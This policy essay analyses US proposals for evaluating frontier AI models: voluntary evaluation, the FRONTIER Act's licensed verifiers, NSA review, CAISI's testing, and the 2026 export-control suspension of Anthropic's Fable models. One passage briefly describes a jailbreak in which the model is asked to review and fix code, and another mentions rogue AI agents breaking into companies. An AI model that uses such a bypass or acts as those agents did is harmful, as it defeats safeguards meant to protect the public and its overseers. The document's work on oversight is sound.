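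In 2026, Anthropic invited METR to study how fast AI development was moving inside the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of how models were progressing, and interviewed the company's researchers. No US law would have entitled an outsider to any of that. The public saw much less than METR did. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers speed up.

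This case shows that an invited evaluator can see a lot, but not that an inspector would have seen less, because no US inspector has had the power to ask. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Government supervisors work alongside a bank's employees, with access that the law gives them, and keep most of what they learn confidential. A company may therefore open its files because it is confident that the contents won't leak, and a law can provide that confidence too.

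Critics also fear that compulsory approval would slow the technology down and protect the companies already in the lead. They have in mind a proposal by Amodei, who called in a June 2026 essay for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under such a system, every new model would have to wait for an examination of uncertain length. A company the size of Google could wait and employ a department to manage the process, but a start-up with one model and enough money for a year might not survive the delay.

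Discretion could also favour companies with friends in government. The White House reportedly decided in August to keep its updated framework for voluntary government testing secret, including the criteria and the list of companies it covers. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) warned in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that such a framework could become as prescriptive as licensing, even though participation was supposedly voluntary. Whether the government cleared or rejected a model, he argued, people would suspect cronyism or lax evaluators. He cited the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of a rejection.

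Londoño's argument only partly supports the administration's position, though. He objects to secret testing by the government, but he doesn't argue that private evaluation must stay voluntary. He thinks evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and he ends by urging Congress to take over setting a framework. Some of his complaints would also apply to the Accord, since it too lets companies keep the evaluators' criteria and results private.

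The worry that compulsory evaluation would delay releases and favor incumbents is strongest against a system like the one for aircraft, where a plane can't fly without a certificate. It is much weaker against a compulsory examination that can't stop a release, such as the Illinois audit. The audit's revenue threshold also exempts start-ups.

### Voluntary evaluation as a first stage

Amodei doesn't think that voluntary commitments are enough. He had already called on governments in September to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace for frontier development generally. Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures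 as first steps towards following this framework voluntarily, which the company hopes "to formalize over time". OpenAI's preferred law would involve licensed private evaluators.

On this view, Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators is an early version of an arrangement that other developers could copy. If another developer refuses, Amodei wants Congress to intervene. The administration has so far proposed no similar fallback, though the Accord says that writing the steps into law might make sense someday.

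Amodei thinks a company can influence its rivals before any law passes, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

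### When a finding hurts

The case for keeping evaluation voluntary indefinitely depends on reputational pressure being strong enough to replace legal penalties. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and he concedes that commercial competition also pushes companies towards lower standards. Reputational pressure is also limited to what people can see. An engineer may turn down a company that has no outside evaluators, but she can't judge it on a redacted finding. Customers may not punish the company either if its model is the best for their work and the danger falls mainly on other people.

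Companies would also have to keep admitting evaluators whose findings had hurt them. METR's November report is an early test, and Anthropic did fairly well. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors may well have liked the news that its research was speeding up.

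It would be much harder for a developer to welcome a finding that its next model was unsafe if it had promised customers a launch within weeks. Some contracts already bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters, which saw one. A developer could also let the agreement lapse and hire a more lenient evaluator. The Accord wouldn't prevent this, because it commits each company to working with an independent evaluator but not to keeping the same one.

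## The case for licensed private evaluators required by law

A licensing law would make it harder for a developer to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. The developer could still change evaluators, but only to another licensed one, and the government could revoke the licence of an evaluator that was too lenient. The evaluators would stay private. Supporters of this arrangement don't trust companies to check themselves and doubt that a government office could keep up with the technology on its own.

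### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), they argued that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They proposed that the government decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete for customers and choose their own methods.

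With self-driving cars, for example, a government could set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles. One private regulator might require simulated tests, and another live data from the cars. If the cars overseen by either regulator exceeded the limit, the government could revoke that regulator's license.

Competition encourages private regulators to find better and cheaper methods, but also to go easy on their customers. The threat of losing their licence is supposed to prevent that. The threat works best when the government can measure results, as it can with road deaths. With AI catastrophes, the government might have no clear result to measure until one happens, so it would have to judge private regulators by their methods and by smaller failures.

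Fathom calls its licensed private evaluators independent verification organizations (IVOs). The version it has promoted in the states differs from Hadfield and Clark's mainly in being voluntary. Hadfield and Clark would legally require companies to have a private regulator. Fathom would give developers that volunteer for verification some protection if someone harmed by their product sues, and would not penalize those that stay out. This protection would make it harder for people harmed by a product to win compensation for a defect that the verifier had missed.

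The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to undergo verification but give legal protection only to the verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, no matter how wrong its assessment was. Victims could still sue the developer under existing law.

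Fathom nevertheless welcomed the bill. It argued that the bill sets one public standard for developers and verifiers, lets competing verifiers improve their methods, and "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". This addresses the concern that a law would lock in today's immature tests.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

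| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A report on each new model by the day of release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
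| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The spending test covers laboratories that have raised billions of dollars but sell little, which the state laws' revenue threshold of $500 million a year can miss. But the top tier still requires high revenue, so a developer that had spent $12 billion and had revenue of $1 billion over three years would need a yearly audit but no IVO, even if its models were as dangerous as any other developer's.

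A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations, license the IVOs and receive incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow", though much of the scheme would depend on those rules. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a future model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

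The sponsors' broader discussion draft in June would have made every large developer hire a licensed auditor every six months, with the threshold for "large" set at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI would have licensed the auditors, according to a summary of the draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The July bill requires licensed verifiers only for the top tier and lets the middle tier use auditors without a federal licence.

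### The framework and the yearly audit

The bill would give large developers a year from enactment to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, a term it defines much as the state laws do. The framework would have to cover topics similar to those the state laws require, including the thresholds at which a developer treats a capability as dangerous. State law lets each company set its own thresholds, but the bill would also require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary could use those requirements to rule out very lax thresholds.

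The yearly audit of compliance with that framework closely resembles the one in Illinois, with the same limits on financial interests and fees and the same deadline for publication. The federal bill would give the auditor access to staff and computer systems as well as documents, which would make it easier to check whether a control described on paper is in use.

The bill is inconsistent about what the government would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary the audit report with redactions, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Congress would need to settle this, because an official who receives only the redacted version can't tell whether the company removed trade secrets or embarrassing information.

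### What a licensed verifier would judge

An IVO would judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough, which a compliance auditor does not do. It would assess the developer's framework, its governance, and how it monitors and responds to risks. The assessment would cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as their release.

The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so on a literal reading, a developer may impose more danger on other people if its model is more useful. Suppose an IVO thought that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths, an expected loss of 10 lives. If the developer could show that the model was likely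 to speed up medical research and save thousands, the model would seem to pass without better safeguards, even if they were cheap.

Two competent IVOs could also reach opposite verdicts on the same model, because there are no agreed numbers for its benefits or risks. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made a related complaint, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standards, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The bill leaves this work to the Under Secretary, who must set minimum requirements for assessments, and to the IVOs.

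The IVO would be entitled to access the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needed for its work. The developer could impose confidentiality terms only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its trade secrets and business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. It would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. If it concluded between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days.

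Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a final report. But the bill doesn't forbid an IVO from showing drafts to the developer.

### Getting and losing a licence

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan setting out the tests and methods it would use, how it would recommend fixes and check them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It would also have to name its subcontractors and describe the qualifications of the people doing the work. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

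The bill gives little detail on what independence means. It has the Under Secretary require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. Its ban on financial interests and results-based fees appears in the rules for the yearly audit but not in the section on IVOs, so the regulations would have to fill the gap. They would also need to cover people who have moved between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and many people qualified to evaluate frontier models have a similar history.

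The rules on revocation come closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems in writing. It might also encourage them to fill their reports with minor weaknesses and recommended fixes, so that they could later point to one of them in their defence.

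An IVO would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or it departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. The Under Secretary could convene expert panels on particular risks to advise on these decisions.

### What one developer would owe

Suppose the bill became law, as introduced, on 1 March 2027. A developer has trained a model above the computing threshold, earned $6 billion, and spent $12 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Both figures exceed the minimums for the top tier, so the developer counts as very large.

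The developer's duty to publish a report with each new model would apply at once. By late August 2027, the Under Secretary would have to set up a channel for incident reports and issue the minimum requirements for frameworks. By 1 March 2028, the developer would have to publish its framework, register with the Under Secretary and hire a compliance auditor.

The developer's deadline for hiring an IVO depends on when the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If that happened on 1 December 2027, the developer would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one. The first assessment report would presumably follow within six months, by about June 2029, more than two years after the law passed.

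If, for example, the IVO reported that the company's monitoring of its own AI agents was too weak, the company would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company would have to send the Under Secretary the IVO's opinion and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The bill doesn't require the company to publish the opinion, so the public could learn that the IVO had found a weakness without learning that it considered the company's remedy inadequate.

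The company would also face no automatic fine for an inadequate remedy. The bill's penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or missing a report. Refusing access for 30 days could cost this company $30 million, or 1.5% of its average yearly revenue. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the fixes. The regulations might go further, because the bill calls for provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". However, that phrase may refer only to the IVOs.

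Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, made this point about outside evaluation generally in a September interview. She said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. A developer may find the bill easier to support because an ordinary adverse report wouldn't stop a release.

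### The power to stop a model

The power to stop a model would belong to the Secretary of Commerce. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral. An order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

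The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided the danger left no time. The developer could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

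Developers could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could therefore delay a launch by up to 45 days without a judge reviewing the reasons for it.

The definition of imminent risk also gives the Secretary more discretion than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A Secretary could argue that a foreseeable risk that exists today is "present" even if the harm might be years away. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could prevent the dispute by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

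Under the bill, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still use export controls, as they did against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026, if they gave another reason.

### Preemption and Trahan's rewrite

As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. The ban doesn't mention whistleblowers, so the protections for them in California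 and Illinois would probably survive.

Obernolte wants one set of rules for the whole country. He argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would protect Americans while giving developers "clear rules of the road". Schruers likewise says that companies need a harmonised national approach, and that preemption "for its own sake" isn't the aim.

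CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But the estimate covers all state AI laws, not just the three overlapping safety laws, and rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

Preemption would also take effect before the duties meant to replace state law. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets no later date for preemption, so it would begin on enactment. Large developers would then have up to a year before they needed a federal framework, and California could not enforce its own requirement during that time. Developers in the top tier might wait far longer for IVOs.

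At the panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, also objected to a three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported. The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The July bill has no expiry date, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of her rewrite, which uses floor preemption, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

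Her rewrite removes the gap before the federal duties begin, because more protective state laws would stay in force. It also removes much of what the industry wanted from a federal law. A developer that had accepted audits in exchange for a single set of national rules would get the audits and might still face different rules in Illinois. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective, which could be difficult if, for example, a state required more frequent audits but gave the auditor less access.

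In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House had not passed the bill by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Trahan's party will have at least 259 House seats in the new Congress, enough to pass her version there without Republicans, but it could still fail in the Senate or be vetoed by the president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in mandatory rules for frontier developers but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive AI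 law within a year.

### What the states have tried

California's SB 813 began as a version of Fathom's voluntary model. The bill Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have had the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in injury lawsuits. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain AI audits and allowed the public to report them for misconduct. As introduced, neither bill required frontier developers to hire an outside evaluator.

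In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Utah may go further on audits. Fiefia says lawmakers there are considering whether to make them mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. He also says they want to avoid expanding the state government, which is one attraction of using private evaluators.

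### Too few verifiers

A licensing law could require more evaluation than evaluators can supply. Axios found that evaluators were already stretched in July. Licensing would add demand, and the independence rules might disqualify some of the organisations now doing the work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government reviews and says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

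The bill's main answer is to delay the duty until a verifier is available. Very large developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement". But a single IVO with room for one client would start that year for every very large developer. If five companies needed verifiers when the year ended and the licensed IVOs could serve only two, the other three would be breaking the law through no fault of their own. The bill has no exception for them, although the attorney general could choose not to sue. The delay also creates a risk that the duty would never begin, because the Under Secretary might never license anyone.

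IVOs could also subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. For example, a general auditing firm could hold the licence and hire SecureBio to test a model's biological abilities. Small organisations could then contribute without running a whole assessment, but they would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The IVO would remain responsible for the result. Subcontracting would make better use of existing experts but would not train new ones.

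The immunity from lawsuits should help too, since few firms would want to risk bankruptcy over a catastrophe at a client. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and what was keeping others out.

A shortage of verifiers would probably not delay new models directly, because the bill doesn't require a developer to get an IVO's approval before a release. It would instead lead to high fees, thin assessments and little choice of verifier. In the co-written CDT paper, Bogen warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. The high thresholds for the top tier reduce that danger for start-ups, though a new verification firm could still struggle to get a licence.

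Those same thresholds limit how large the market can grow. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, says it focuses on a "handful of companies". Hadfield and Clark's model needs several private regulators competing for business, but so few customers may not be enough to support them. If only two IVOs held licences and one proved too lenient, revoking its licence would send all its clients to the other, which might not have the staff to take them. The Under Secretary might then hesitate to revoke the licence, even though the threat of revocation is supposed to keep verifiers honest.

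## The case for government testing and the case against relying on private audits

Critics of licensed private verifiers make two arguments. The first is that only the government has the authority, the classified knowledge and the power to stop a dangerous model. The second is that auditors who compete for developers' business will compete on speed and cost, so their approval will give false reassurance. A person can accept either argument without the other, since a market of auditors could be a bad idea even if government testers did no better.

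### The argument for a government decision

Representative Josh Gottheimer said in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that the government "should be the one testing" new models and should either clear them or ask for changes. On 10 November 2026, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give that job to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency.

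As MeriTalk describes the bill, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The developer would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, and the FRONTIER Act gives its verifiers no such power.

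In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should vet the most powerful AI models before they reach the public, as it already does with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. A model that failed its review would stay off the market. He criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

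Access to classified information is probably the best reason to involve the government in that decision. A private evaluator can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but judging how much that skill would help foreign hackers requires intelligence on what they can already do. Sexton would therefore require every review to include consultation with the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security.

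He doesn't insist that government employees run the tests, though. He considers CAISI and licensed private verifiers the two strongest options and finds faults in both. CAISI could access classified information more easily, but agencies can be slow, and a president could misuse the power to block releases. Private verifiers might be better protected from the White House, but developers would pay them, and badly designed rules could lead them to approve models with little scrutiny.

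### The argument against a market of auditors

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that a market for private verifiers would almost automatically produce rubber stamps. The government would set minimum safety rules, and developers would choose who checks their compliance. A verifier that asked for more than the minimum would take longer and cost more, so its clients would go elsewhere. The verifiers that survived would do the minimum as quickly and cheaply as they could.

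Supporters of licensing answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Scholl replies that a strict verifier loses clients at once, while the penalty for leniency may come a decade later and may be too small to threaten the firm. He thinks the same incentives led credit-rating agencies to give their best ratings to bad packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis.

Customers often correct this sort of failure. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because her own property could burn. But Scholl points out that some AI buyers may prefer a lightly checked model, since they would get more useful features and wouldn't suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

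The obvious fix is to assign verifiers to developers at random. Scholl says this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods, which was the reason for using a market. But some competition could probably survive, because a government could assign the work itself and give more of it to the verifiers that did it best. It would need a way to identify those verifiers, which is hard when catastrophes are rare.

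Scholl is criticising Fathom's voluntary version of the idea, but developers would also choose their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, so most of his argument applies there too. It doesn't follow that the government should do the testing. Scholl also rejects the hope that independent verifiers could keep the facts separate from politics. His example is vaccines, which are politically contested even though they are safe. Politics is at least as much of a problem for a federal agency whose director the White House can remove.

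### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI already does a voluntary version of the testing that Gottheimer and Sexton want, under agreements that a developer can leave at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, according to The Next Web, and later renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, which signed the White House Accord in September, was not among these five developers.

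The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. CAISI concentrates on national security, which The Next Web takes to include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour that people might struggle to control. CAISI has access that few private evaluators could match. Developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

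By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. Its announcement didn't include the models' names or the test results. The original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (AI Safety Newsletter, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*).

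CAISI also has no power to demand documents or to delay or block a release. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could legally release the model without submitting it to CAISI.

CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for reliable and systematic testing. The Next Web puts its staff at fewer than 200, though $15 million would presumably pay for far fewer after computing costs. Congress has never formally authorised the office. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised it and given it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Sexton wants at least that much funding whether CAISI or private verifiers do the vetting.

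Gottheimer's bill also depends heavily on funding, because it would let a developer release a model if the government missed its own deadline. The clause protects companies from an agency that fails to act on an application, but it also means that an understaffed NSA could make developers wait without testing their models. If six models arrived in the same two months and the agency had enough staff to test only three, the other three could go on sale untested.

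### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which moved much of the work on dangerous hacking abilities from CAISI to the security agencies. The order gave those agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the process, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

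The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together.

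The order says none of this authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Its benchmark covers only hacking, so a model mediocre at hacking but very good at biology might never qualify for early access.

On 3 August the White House said that the framework was final, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

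Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because a published hacking test could guide attackers and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Londoño accepts that the tests may need protection but sees no reason to hide what counts as a covered model or the criteria for judging one. He also notes that it is unclear whether a company would still be liable for the damage if it made a false safety claim and the government cleared the model anyway.

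The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities, work for the agencies involved, and take no money from AI developers. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision.

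This proposal weakens the argument that classified knowledge is a reason for government employees to do all the testing. People outside government can hold security clearances. Gottheimer is right that most of today's evaluators couldn't replace an NSA review, but Congress could fund evaluators capable of doing so.

### How the government stopped Fable

Ten days after the order disclaimed mandatory approval, the government forced a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It reserved Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for trusted organisations.

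On 12 June, a Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both inside and outside the United States. This included the company's own employees. The order didn't cover all non-citizens, because export rules don't count lawful residents as foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

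The letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and that nobody had found a method that broadly defeated them.

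Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small. But the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't check either side's account.

The legal basis for Commerce's order was an "is informed" requirement, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

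The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export only when the company "releases" the technology to them. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The government could argue that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of answers. But the rules on foreigners inside the country exclude the machine-readable form of software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

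The government first let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

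Anthropic added new classifiers, systems that detect and block certain requests, to stop more hacking tasks. The classifiers also caught some ordinary coding work, which Anthropic sent to an older model. The company promised the government access to future models and their safeguards before release. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic said CAISI had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Still, Fox Business reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* said it was also unclear how much competitive pressure had mattered.

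### What the record says about government testing

The Fable case supports Gottheimer and Sexton's argument about power, because no private evaluator could have done what the government did. It removed a model from the market within hours, and a little over two weeks later the developer had tightened its safeguards and promised earlier access.

But it is a poor example of government testing. By Sexton's account, the order came after another company found the jailbreak and alerted officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety tests. It wasn't based on a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals. CAISI's known contribution was to check the repaired safeguards afterwards.

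Export law is also a clumsy substitute for a power to block releases. It stopped Fable completely only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer able to do that could legally have kept selling the model to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

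**Politics.** The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable and faced no such order, and asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic. The government also decided to restrict access to a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. This is some evidence that it wasn't singling out Anthropic, but without published criteria nobody can tell whether it treated the two companies equally.

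CAISI has also had political trouble. The White House chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director and pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his link to the company. He had given up valuable stock and moved across the country for the job. Other researchers with the right experience might hesitate to take it.

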